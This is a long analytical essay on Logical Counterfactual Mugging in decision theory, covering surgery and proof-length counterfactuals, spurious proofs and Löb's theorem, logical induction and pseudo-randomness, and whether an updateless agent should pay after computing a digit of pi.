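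There are two ways to stop the agent from profiting in this way. The problem can require her to answer before she has time to calculate the digit, which makes it much like a coin but excludes the agents for whom the difference between a digit and a coin was supposed to matter. Or the predictor can also interfere with the copy's calculation so that it confirms the message. A reader of the 2012 post considered a version in which the agent's verification malfunctions and reports "even", but complained that it requires her to doubt her own mental faculties. This is also surgery again, because the predictor has to find every part of the program that could expose the lie.

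### Comparing proofs

Another reader of the 2012 post imagined an agent that would be easy to test, a program in which one part calculates the digit and another decides whether to pay, given the result. The predictor can check each part separately, so it can find out how the second part would respond to "even" although the first part will never output it. The discussion then produced a more general rule that doesn't require the program to have separate parts.

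When the digit is odd, the predictor can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay", because a false premise implies everything. But one proof may be much shorter than the other. Suppose the agent's program pays when it finds that the digit is even. The proof that the agent pays assumes that the digit is even and follows from the program in a few lines. The proof that the agent doesn't pay has to calculate the digit, find that it is odd, and derive the result from the contradiction. Under the proposed rule, the predictor accepts the conditional with the shorter proof.

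For a digit that is hard to calculate, this gives the same values as surgery without requiring the predictor to find a particular expression in the code. The best policy is to pay on even digits and make this easy to prove. An agent who deliberates for a long time before deciding to pay could lose the reward if a proof that follows her deliberation is longer than a calculation of the digit.

The problem is worse when the digit is easy to calculate. One participant asked why the agent should suffer if the parity has a very short proof and she can't arrange for any proof about herself to be shorter. For example, the first decimal digit of pi is 1, so assuming that it is even leads to a contradiction almost immediately. From that contradiction, it is about equally easy to prove that the agent pays or that she doesn't. Her reward may then depend on small details of how the predictor writes its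 proofs.

The reply was that a logical coin perhaps has to be harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as obvious as whether 1 equals 1, even a causal agent could work it out beforehand and would never have committed to paying. It isn't clear, then, that an updateless agent should pay either. This seems reasonable for obvious facts, but it also means that whether a fact counts as a coin depends on how much the people in the story can prove, and that it can stop counting as one as they get better at mathematics.

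### Proofs that mislead

Comparing proof lengths is meant to exclude valid proofs that give bad answers to "what if" questions. Soares and Fallenstein met such proofs in their second attempt, which treats the world as a program that contains the agent's program. Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and checks each available action against each outcome. It picks the first action for which Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the outcome follows if the agent takes that action. Nobody has to identify the agent's copies beforehand, because a proof about the world covers them wherever they are.

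The procedure handles some hard cases well. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply it to a blackmailer who has the agent's original source code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The procedure first looks for an action that provably leads to no loss. It finds no such proof for paying, but it finds one for refusing, because the blackmailer leaves an agent alone if its code implies refusal. The procedure needs an unlimited ability to tell whether a proof exists, which no computer has. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best decision, not write a practical program.

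The procedure fails more seriously when it evaluates a very simple agent. Suppose High leads to an outcome worth 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1, and the agent is a program that always outputs Low. The axioms prove that it never outputs Med. A false premise implies anything, so they also prove that if it outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure tries Med before High, it returns Med as the best action. Proofs like this are called *spurious*, and a predictor who accepts any proof that starts from "the digit is even" can use them to show that the agent would take any given action.

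An agent can also mislead itself. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent choosing between 5 and 10 units of value. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, and it knows that if there is a proof that taking the 10 yields nothing, it will find that proof before any proof that taking the 10 yields 10. Suppose the axioms prove that the agent takes the 5. Then they also prove that it doesn't take the 10. An if-then statement with a false premise is true, so they prove that if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing. The agent finds this proof first and takes the 5. So if the axioms prove that the agent takes the 5, it does, and the axioms can prove this conditional too. By Löb's theorem, whenever the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S", they also prove S. They therefore prove that the agent takes the 5, and it does.

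In Nesov's repair, the agent first looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A reliable set of axioms can't prove something that the agent would then make false, so no such proof exists and the misleading conditionals never arise. People call this "playing chicken with the universe". Benson-Tilsen shows that for the kind of agent he studies, only this approach, or the equivalent one of looking first for the best conceivable result of each action, guarantees the best choice. He doesn't find it very satisfying, because the agent deliberately damages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it had the chance. The rule also doesn't help an agent that trusts somebody else's proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that fails because a malicious helper gives it a valid but spurious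 proof.

The repair doesn't help the predictor in Logical Counterfactual Mugging either. It relies on an agent adding a rule to its own program that makes its choices impossible to prove in advance, and nobody can make the digits of pi unprovable in this way.

### Does a shorter proof give the right answer?

Scott Garrabrant proposed a general version of the proof-length rule at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. He conjectured that if a proof that A implies B is much shorter than any proof that A implies not-B, then B really would be true if A were true. People at the workshop jokingly called this the "Trolljecture" because it looked obviously wrong but they struggled to refute it.

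*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with a simple example. An agent chooses between action 1, which pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2, which pays 5. It takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 pays 10. It finds none, so it takes action 2. Since almost everyone thinks Peano arithmetic is consistent, it is natural to say that action 1 would have paid 10.

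But Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Suppose it took action 1 and didn't get 0. Then arithmetic is consistent and the agent's search succeeded, so there is a proof that the agent gets 10 if it takes action 1. Adding these suppositions to the axioms would give a system that proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. So the suppositions contradict each other. There is no proof that the agent gets 10 if it takes action 1, and the rule gives the wrong answer. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some length, both conditionals become provable, but the wrong one still has a much shorter proof.

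According to the post, the proof goes wrong by inferring a cause from its effect. It assumes that the agent took action 1 and concludes that the agent's search must have succeeded. When people ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, they usually hold the earlier causes fixed and consider only the effects. In a causal graph, one can do this by cutting the arrows that lead into the action, but a proof can go from effects to causes as easily as from causes to effects.

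*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to fix this by adding to the premises whatever one wants to hold fixed, even if the premises then contradict each other. It gives a statement a value near 1 if its shortest proof is much shorter than the shortest proof of its negation. With the consistency of arithmetic among the premises, there is a very short proof that action 1 pays 10, while the proof that it doesn't has to use Gödel's theorem. This gives the right answer here, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to this version too.

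The revised measure gives little information about easy digits, because when the premises contradict each other within a few steps, every statement has a short proof and no value can come close to 0 or 1. The post suggests that this may be correct. Mathematicians could say quite a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since its proof is very long, but much less about an obvious falsehood. But before Russell found his paradox, they had reasoned fairly coherently from axioms about sets that lead to a contradiction very quickly. People's ability to think about impossible cases seems to depend partly on which contradictions they have noticed, which the length of the shortest proof doesn't reflect.

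A later proposal, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds on logical induction, a method that assigns prices to mathematical statements as if people were betting on them. It uses proof length to give definite answers about impossible worlds, but the answers can't always be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen. Proof lengths can allow a value of one half for each event, each pair and each set of three. The values of the four statements that say "one of these three events will happen" then add up to 2, but probabilities would add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the four sets. A predictor could still use such values to decide whom to reward, but an agent couldn't simply put them into an expected-value calculation like the one that gives $4,950.

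### Whether the question has an answer

Dai came to believe that there is no objective answer to what an agent with a given source code would do if 1 or the 10,001st digit of pi were even. What the predictor computes is therefore more or less arbitrary and depends on the predictor's own code. If the agent knew that code and expected a large enough reward, she would rewrite herself to get the answer she wanted. If the predictor uses surgery, she might put the whole calculation of the digit into one clearly marked expression. If the predictor compares proofs, she would make it as easy as possible to prove that she pays.

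Dai argued from this that no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent if every predictor of this kind is allowed, because for any algorithm, some predictor will give that algorithm's users a reason to change their code.

Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. When the agent learns a fact by observation, one can say exactly where it enters her program. The 10,000th digit of pi is a step harder to isolate, but one can still trace its influence because most of what she knows doesn't depend on it. The parity of 1 affects far more of her thinking, so separating out its influence would be difficult, and how to do it is far from obvious. He still trusted that the method extends to such cases. He also conceded that the result depends on how the predictor understands the question, which is a large part of what Dai was claiming.

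Dai's broader conclusion is less damaging than it sounds. A predictor could also reward only agents whose programs are written in a particular language, and no decision theory can protect an agent from that. The usual response is to judge decision theories only on problems where the payoff depends on what agents do. Benson-Tilsen builds this into his model by requiring that agents who take the same action receive the same result.

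His requirement shows what is wrong with surgery, though. Take a program that pays if it calculates that the 10,001st digit of pi is even, and another that never pays. The digit is 5, so neither program will ever pay, whatever anyone tells it. Yet a predictor who uses surgery gives $10,000 to the first and nothing to the second, and so does one who compares proofs, even though the programs differ only in how they are written. The message version avoids this problem if what an agent does includes how she would respond to false messages. I therefore think it is the best of the four, although it replaces what she would do if the digit were even with what she would do if she were told so.

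## When a pseudo-random outcome counts as chance for an agent

Every expected value for the digit of pi so far assumes that even and odd each have probability one half for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. Standard probability theory rules out this intuitive assumption. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, pointed out that someone who must bet on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question and observed that the same difficulty arises for anything that follows logically from what a person already knows.

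### Why a coherent bettor has to know the digit

An assignment of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the standard rules. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states three of them for mathematical statements: a trivial truth has probability 1, equivalent statements have the same probability, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth and so has probability 1, however long its proof. "The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even" is a theorem, so a coherent agent is certain of it before she calculates anything.

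*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same conclusion from the single rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In ordinary logic every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. A perfectly coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

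If the agent's prior in Logical Counterfactual Mugging already gives "even" probability 1, the policy of paying is worth −$100 from the start. An updateless agent with a coherent prior therefore refuses to pay, just as an updateful agent does, because she was never uncertain about the digit's parity. The two can disagree only if the prior gives both "even" and "odd" positive probability.

The main argument for coherence is that an agent whose probabilities are incoherent will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If she gives "even" a probability of one half, she will sell a bookmaker, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the 10,000th digit is even. The digit is even, so she is bound to lose 50 cents. But the bookmaker can be sure of this profit only if he knows the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point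 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. She loses because the bookmaker has done more arithmetic, which hardly shows that she reasoned badly with what she had.

There are also problems in which no agent can both know everything that follows from her own program and choose the best option. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe one with two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the first, and nothing otherwise. An agent who knew every logical fact would know which option her program takes. If it takes the first, the second is worth 1 and would be the better choice. If it takes the second, that option is worth nothing and the first would be the better choice.

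Hacking and others proposed applying the rule about implication only once somebody has proved the implication. That allows an agent to be unsure about the digit, but it also allows her to be 99 per cent sure, for no reason, that it is odd. A more basic difficulty is that obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes this point about any estimate that comes from limited computing resources, and notes that the statistician I. J. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities". A theory for limited reasoners therefore needs a standard that is weaker than coherence but still rules out groundless confidence about remote digits.

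### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker. In their setting, each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which she will buy or sell its share. A slow process proves theorems one after another, which gradually settles the shares.

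A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices from which no such trader can make unlimited profits while keeping its possible losses limited. The bookmaker who calculates one digit and wins 50 cents doesn't violate this definition, because a trader would have to be able to repeat such wins forever.

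The paper includes an algorithm that produces such prices by combining the possible traders into one very large trader and setting each day's prices so that this combined trader makes no trades. One of Yuan's readers explained that a fixed-point theorem guarantees such prices exist, because the paper requires every trader to react gradually to price changes. A trader can't, for example, buy at 60 cents and suddenly sell at 61. The algorithm needs more computing time than any individual trader, and nobody proposes using it in practice.

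### Pseudo-randomness relative to a reasoner

A digit can look random to one reasoner and not to another, so a definition of chance has to mention the reasoner. Frequencies alone don't show that a sequence is unpredictable. Half the terms in the sequence even, odd, even, odd, … are even, but anyone who bets on "even" at every other term, starting with the first, wins every time. The number 0.123456789101112…, formed by writing the whole numbers one after another, is *normal*, meaning that every block of digits occurs in the long run as often as it would in a random sequence, but anyone can easily work out any given digit.

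The definition in *Logical Induction* uses rules for selecting bets. A selection rule gives each statement in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1, which one can think of as the size of a bet, and the weights must add up to infinity so that the betting never effectively stops. Let T_i be 1 if the *i*th statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let w_i be its weight. The sequence is pseudo-random with frequency *p*, relative to a class of selection rules, if for every rule in the class

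(w_1 T_1 + … + w_n T_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) approaches *p* as *n* grows.

In other words, nobody who uses those rules can find a part of the sequence where true statements are more or less common than *p*.

Whether a sequence passes this test depends on the class of rules. For example, the sequence might state, for each successive digit of pi, that the digit is even. A rule that can calculate each digit in time gives weight 1 to the true statements and 0 to the rest, so the weighted fraction of true statements is always 1. In a class of slower rules, that fraction may approach one half under every rule. The digits are the same in both cases, so whether they are pseudo-random depends on who is trying to predict them.

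For a logical inductor, the relevant class contains the rules that a computer can efficiently apply to the inductor's own prices, again with bets that change gradually as the prices change. Including the prices matters because one of these rules is to bet on "even" whenever the price of "even" falls clearly below 45 cents, and an inductor that often set that price too low would lose money to this rule.

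### What the prices approach

The central result for digits of pi applies to a list of statements if a computer can write out the list efficiently, the axioms prove or disprove each statement, and the list is pseudo-random with frequency *p* relative to the rules just described. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price for the *n*th statement on day *n* then approaches *p* as *n* grows.

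If this failed, a trader could profit from it. Suppose half the statements are true but the price is 40 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on each of those days, paying at most 40 cents and receiving 50 cents on average. If it waits for earlier shares to pay out before buying many more, it can limit its possible losses while its profits grow without bound. No such trader can exist against a logical inductor, so the price can be that low on only finitely many days. The same argument with selling rules out prices that are too high.

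For example, the *n*th statement could be that the Ack(*n*, *n*)th decimal digit of pi is even, where Ack is the Ackermann function. On its usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The statements are easy to write down, but only the first few are practical to check. If no efficient rule can pick out the even digits at these positions, the prices of successive statements approach 50 cents. The paper's own example is the statement that the digit is a 7, for which the price approaches 10 cents.

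These prices are temporary, because each statement is provable or refutable, so the price of its share eventually goes to $1 or $0. For a statement far down the list, the price typically stays near 50 cents for a very long time, until a proof either way becomes feasible to compute.

The result depends on an unproven assumption about pi. Yuan notes that it is still an open question whether pi is normal, and normality would not be enough. Oesterheld and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody has established whether the *n*th digit can be guessed better than chance in fewer than about *n* steps of computation. There is good evidence that the digits behave like random ones, but only statistical evidence.

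The theorem guarantees that the prices will eventually be close to one half, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. Another theorem in the paper shows that a logical inductor still counts as one even if all its prices on day 23 are ruined, for example by setting them all to 0. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists the lack of useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs as one of the gaps in the theory.

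This matters because Omega asks about a single digit on a single day. A logical inductor could price "the 10,000th digit is odd" at 99 cents that day and still satisfy the definition. The argument for one half has to rest on the digit being one of many similar ones, about half of which are even, and on the agent having no further information about it. This reasoning is sensible, and the theorem shows that it works in the long run, but the theorem doesn't require it in any particular case.

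Garrabrant and colleagues also consider statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Within a group, the statements are all true or all false, depending on the parity of one Ackermann digit. The overall share of truths never settles, so this list isn't pseudo-random in the sense above. A stronger version of the theorem covers it by considering only patient rules, which limit how much is bet before the results of earlier bets are known. The prices again approach one half. But after a group of a billion true statements, the inductor's record looks terrible, because it has just priced each of them at 50 cents.

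Omega could also make a billion offers that all depend on the 10,000th digit. Someone who always pays would then lose $100 billion, with no gains elsewhere to balance it. Before the calculation, she could still reasonably assign each offer a probability of one half, but she could not count on the offers to average out, as she could if each depended on a different digit.

### Learning which bets pay

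Savage asked about betting, and a logical inductor only sets probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues instead define a standard for choices. In their main example, an agent may take a sure 0.6 or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, she should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Their intuition is that she should take the 0.6 if nobody can predict the digit. If she could calculate it first, she would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so calculating it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.2.

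Their agent faces an endless series of such choices. In each round she picks an option and estimates her reward. She also considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are programs that name an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. She is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if she meets two conditions. First, her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she may ignore it only if she has taken the options it names in test rounds, and the total by which her rewards in those rounds fall short of its promises grows without limit.

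Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take either the 2^*t*th binary digit of pi or a sure amount *x*, which changes from round to round. One hypothesis is to take *x*, with a promised reward of exactly *x*. The reward is always as promised, so from some round on she must estimate at least *x*. Another is to take the digit, with a promised reward of 0.49. If she can't predict the digits, her tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so she must also estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for every number below one half. Her estimates therefore end up at or above the larger of *x* and one half, minus a margin that shrinks to zero, and since she may not overestimate, she has to earn that much. She can do this only by taking the digit when *x* is below one half and the sure amount when *x* is above it, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

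Oesterheld and colleagues call a series of payoffs random if no rule within a given computing limit can choose in advance a set of rounds whose average payoff differs from the stated mean. They prove that if one option has such payoffs, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of their stated means.

Their standard resembles logical induction, which partly inspired it, and their algorithm also works like a market. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and one that promises more reward than it delivers runs out of money. But the theory doesn't define what reward the agent would have received from an option it did not take. They leave this out deliberately, because such counterfactuals cause problems when a logical inductor is combined with ordinary expected-value calculations. Their agent learns to bet at even odds on remote binary digits, but the theory doesn't require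 it to do so at the first opportunity. They hold that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, so Savage's request for a full account of the resources that thinking takes remains unmet.

### From belief to payment

An agent can treat a digit as chance in her beliefs, in her bets, or in what she does once she knows the answer. The result on pseudo-random frequencies is good support for doing so in beliefs. It shows that an agent isn't confused if she gives "even" a probability of one half before calculating the digit, and that a reasoner whom no efficient bookmaker can exploit forever will come to assign that probability for suitable lists of digits.

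Betting on the digit as if it were a coin requires more, because the offer itself may carry information. Suppose a bookmaker who can calculate the digits sells 45-cent tickets that pay $1 if the digit is even, but offers them only when it is odd. A buyer who keeps assigning probability one half to "even" expects to gain 5 cents on each ticket but loses 45. Oesterheld and colleagues let the selection rules use whatever the offers reveal, so these digits don't count as random for the buyer, and an agent who meets their standard will learn to stop buying. Their theorem supports betting at even odds only when the offers don't reveal the digits. It also concerns averages over many rounds, so it doesn't cover a single bet with everything at stake.

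Neither theory specifies whether an agent should keep using the probability of one half after she has calculated the digit. A logical inductor's price for "the 10,000th digit is even" correctly moves to $1 once a proof arrives, because it represents the reasoner's current belief. An updateful agent evaluates paying at this new price and gets −$100. An updateless agent uses the price of about 50 cents from before the proof and gets $4,950. Both agents can use the same logical inductor for their beliefs, because the definition of a logical inductor doesn't specify which day's prices a decision should use.

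An agent who pays Omega every time violates the standard set by the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, so the theory may seem to answer the question. Suppose Omega makes a long series of offers, each on a new digit, which it announces before the agent chooses. One hypothesis recommends refusing when the digit is even, and promises $0 on even digits and $10,000 on odd ones. An agent who always pays gets $10,000 on odd digits and never refuses on even ones, so no test can count against the hypothesis. She must therefore come to estimate at least $0 on even digits and $10,000 on odd ones. But she loses $100 on every even digit, so she overestimates by about $50 a round on average, which the standard forbids.

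This result comes from the way the theory scores an agent. Oesterheld and colleagues aim for the choice that brings the highest reward in the present round, regardless of its effect on other rounds. They say that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, which here also means refusing to pay. An agent who pays rejects that way of scoring. She earns an average of $4,950 a round across the series, while an agent who refuses earns nothing. The unpredictability of pi is irrelevant to which way of scoring is right.

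### A card game without Omega

Scott Garrabrant devised the card game from *Embedded Agency*, and Demski later recommended it because it avoids the question of what Omega computes. Alice receives a High or a Low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High. They play once, in separate rooms, and Bob is very good at working out how Alice thinks.

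Bob's losses give him a reason to be honest. If he really thinks the card is High with probability *q*, he expects to lose

(1 − *q*)*p*² + *q*(1 − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

Suppose Alice always shows a Low card and hides a High one. When her card is Low, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. When it is High, Bob sees that she is hiding it and says 1, so she loses $1. Her average loss is $0.50. If she never shows either card, Bob learns nothing and says one half, so she loses $0.25 every time. Hiding a Low card therefore costs her $0.25, but always hiding it saves her $0.75 when her card is High. In Counterfactual Mugging, Low corresponds to the asking outcome and High to the reward outcome.

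Mixing the two policies doesn't help. If Alice shows a Low card with probability *s*, a hidden card is High with probability 1/(2 − *s*), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − *s*)), which rises steadily from 0.25 at *s* = 0 to 0.50 at *s* = 1. No policy can bring her average loss below 0.25 as long as Bob's probabilities are accurate. Those probabilities average one half over the two cards, and her average loss is the average of their squares, which equals one quarter plus their variance. Anything that lets Bob tell the cards apart adds to the variance and so to her loss.

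Garrabrant liked this version because nobody can suspect the predictor of a trick. Bob isn't offering Alice anything, and she creates the situation herself by wanting to keep a secret. Leong objected that in a one-shot game there is no real reason to hide a Low card unless Bob is a rather powerful predictor, and he is right that Bob must be good. Suppose Bob is confident about whether Alice hides or shows Low cards, and is correct with probability *a*. If she hides them and he wrongly thinks she shows them, he says 1 and she loses a dollar whatever her card is. Her average loss is therefore 0.25*a* + (1 − *a*) if she hides Low cards and 0.5*a* + 0.125(1 − *a*) if she shows them. Hiding is better only when *a* is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent, whereas in Nesov's problem a predictor slightly better than guessing is enough.

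In a long series of games, Bob could learn Alice's habits just from the cards he has seen. Alice would then have an ordinary reason to hide Low cards, because showing one would cost her money in later games. The game resembles Counterfactual Mugging only when they play it once, and the theorems about long sequences guarantee nothing about a single game.

### When a computer deals the cards

In Demski's variant, a pseudo-random number generator deals the card. Alice's average loss, taken over many deals with a Bob who foresees her policy each time, depends on who can work out the card from the generator's rule:

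| Who can work out the card | Always show Low | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Alice only | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Bob only | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Both players | $0.50 | $0.50 |

When neither Alice nor Bob can predict the card, the losses are the same as with a shuffled pack. If Bob can work out the card, hiding it is useless, because he says 1 for High and 0 for Low whatever Alice does. Now suppose he can study the generator and make a guess that is right with probability *r*. If Alice never shows her card, Bob says *r* when his guess is High and 1 − *r* when it is Low. On average, hiding a Low card then costs her *r*(1 − *r*), and hiding a High card saves her 3*r*(1 − *r*). The saving is three times the cost, but both shrink as Bob's guesses improve. They are 75 and 25 cents at *r* = 0.5, 27 and 9 cents at *r* = 0.9, and zero at *r* = 1. So never showing the card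 saves Alice money on average unless Bob can predict it with certainty.

The card therefore has to be pseudo-random relative to Bob. If Bob knew the card, he would have no interest in what Alice does with the other card. In Logical Counterfactual Mugging, by contrast, Omega has already found the digit when it makes the request, and it cares about the agent's response to the other parity only because the problem says so. The card game gives Alice a natural reason to act on a mathematical possibility that turns out to be false, but only while Bob can't rule that possibility out.

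In the row where only Alice can predict the card, suppose she works out before the deal that hers will be Low. She then never chooses a policy while giving High and Low equal chances, so showing the card looks best to her from the start. But Bob can foresee that she reasons this way, so when she works out that her card will be High and doesn't show it, he will take that as proof that it is High. She loses 50 cents per deal on average, whereas she would lose 25 if she ignored her calculation.

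## Whether to pay after working out the digit

In 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, argued that an agent should keep basing its decision on the probabilities it had before calculating the digit. In his post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, he asked what program an agent would write to face Omega if the agent couldn't calculate the digit but the program could. He found the answer startling and warned that the post was "very speculative and probably confused."

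### The successor argument

Slepnev had first set out the argument in numbered steps in the discussion under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a post by Wei Dai about two agents who gain under different values of a digit. Both posts use the millionth digit of pi. With the stakes from 2012, the premises are:

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have precommitted to doing.
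2. Precommitting to a choice amounts to writing a *successor*, a program that will face the choice in the writer's place.
3. The writer can't calculate the digit. The successor can, and the writer receives whatever the successor wins or loses.
4. The writer has one bit to choose, which is whether the successor pays when asked.
5. Choosing that bit amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

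A writer who thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even would accept this bet, so she writes a successor that pays. If a good decision theory recommends whatever an agent using it would have precommitted to doing, the successor's own theory should also recommend paying, even when the fact that the digit is even is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev concluded that the writer's uncertainty has to be "frozen" into the successor's goals as a logical prior, a set of weights on mathematical possibilities that later calculation does not change.

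If the writer gives "odd" a probability of *p*, the bet is worth 10,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars. This is positive whenever *p* is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent, so she doesn't need to think odd and even equally likely. But the calculation does require some probability, and Slepnev conceded that his argument might only show that it is strange to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities at all.

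### A straight bet and a mugging

If the successor can calculate the digit, it is natural to ask why the writer doesn't have it do so and take only the winning side. In an ordinary bet, that is what she should do. The posts don't work out the difference in dollars, but it is a short calculation from Slepnev's stakes. The figures below are that calculation, with odd and even at one half each:

| Offer and policy | Digit odd | Digit even | Average |
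|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bet: accept without calculating | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Straight bet: calculate, accept only if odd | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Mugging: pay when asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Mugging: calculate, refuse if even | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Calculating the digit before a straight bet is worth $50, so the bettor should do so if the calculation costs less than $50. In the mugging, calculating the digit does no harm if the agent pays anyway, but it costs her $4,950 on average if it leads her to refuse.

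A bettor who knows the digit can accept on odd and refuse on even, and refusing on even doesn't reduce what she wins on odd. In the mugging, the $10,000 on odd depends on whether the agent would pay on even, so she can't keep the gain and avoid the loss. The writer's choice is therefore like a bet made without knowing the digit, even though her successor will be able to see it.

### Does the writer choose only one bit?

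Nesov doubted that the writer has only one bit to choose. Before she can calculate the digit, she can write a successor that does one thing if it is odd and another if it is even. People often write such instructions for observations they haven't made yet. Another participant, Tyrrell, answered that this rule would add nothing here. Omega asks for payment only when the digit is even, so an instruction for what to do when asked already applies only to even digits.

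Tyrrell's answer depends on how the predictor works. If it runs an exact copy of the successor, the copy gets the request even when the digit is odd. The writer then has more than one bit to choose, and her best option is Dai's $5,000 policy of paying only when the digit is odd. The premise is safer if the predictor alters the successor's code or compares proofs about it, as the last row of the table assumes.

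Even then, the bit may not be all that matters. *Doubts about Updatelessness* compares two logical inductors. In one, the traders with most of the money calculate the digit so obscurely that Omega's surgery misses the calculation. In the other, surgery changes what the traders do. Omega can reach different verdicts on the two because of how they calculate, so a writer who faces this Omega has to write clear code as well as choose the right bit. The post's objection is that Omega is then rewarding an agent's way of thinking and not its actions.

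Nesov accepted Tyrrell's point but drew the opposite conclusion. If Omega asks only when the digit is even, a successor that hears the request knows that the $10,000 was never available, so the one bit should be "refuse". He contrasted this with a physical coin, where an agent who sees tails learns which of two possible worlds she is in, and the other still counts in her calculation. If she learns the digit instead, she finds out which worlds exist, and the other no longer counts because a world that doesn't exist has no value.

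Slepnev first wrote that Nesov's point defeated his argument and later added "no, it doesn't", without giving a reason. One reason is that the writer has already allowed for it. She knows from the start that Omega will ask only if the digit is even and that the successor will then have no chance of the reward. She counted that case as a $100 loss and still wants the successor to pay. Nesov's point therefore shows that a successor that judges for itself will disagree with its writer. Which of them is right depends on the first premise.

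Nesov returned to the disagreement in 2012. Updateless decision theory compares strategies over a fixed collection of possible worlds, and an agent who makes an ordinary observation learns only where she is in that collection. A mathematical discovery can change the collection itself, and so change the value of a strategy. He compared this to learning something new about one's own goals. He didn't know how an agent should balance a strategy's values before and after the discovery, but for this puzzle he leaned towards not paying.

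### Doing what one would have precommitted to

The usual reason for accepting the first premise is stability. Agents who refuse Omega but would have agreed beforehand have a reason to rewrite themselves, which the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* considers risky in an AI. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that, under ordinary expected-utility theory, an agent offered the chance today to become one that will pay tomorrow should accept. The comment concludes that any theory an agent would not want to replace must be fully updateless.

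This is a good reason to make the change while there is time, but a weaker reason to pay if the agent never made it. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, an agent whom Omega has already approached can't justify paying by becoming updateless afterwards. Whether a successor pays can also depend on the decision theory of the agent that wrote it. Suppose Omega made its forecast before the agent rewrote itself and asks for the money later. A successor written by a causal agent refuses, because the rewriting can't have caused the forecast, but one written by an evidential agent may pay, because the rewriting is evidence about what Omega foresaw. So telling an agent to do what it would have precommitted to is ambiguous unless we specify when it would have precommitted and which decision theory would have guided it.

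Schwarz agrees that someone who can commit before a Newcomb prediction should do so, but he points out that committing turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of deciding from its own information and goals. The contrast between carrying out a plan and deciding is less sharp for a computer program, which always carries out its code. But someone writing a successor program can still either add a line that makes it pay or give it a theory under which paying is best. Her expected gain is the same either way, so the bet on the digit is not an argument for the theory over the line of code.

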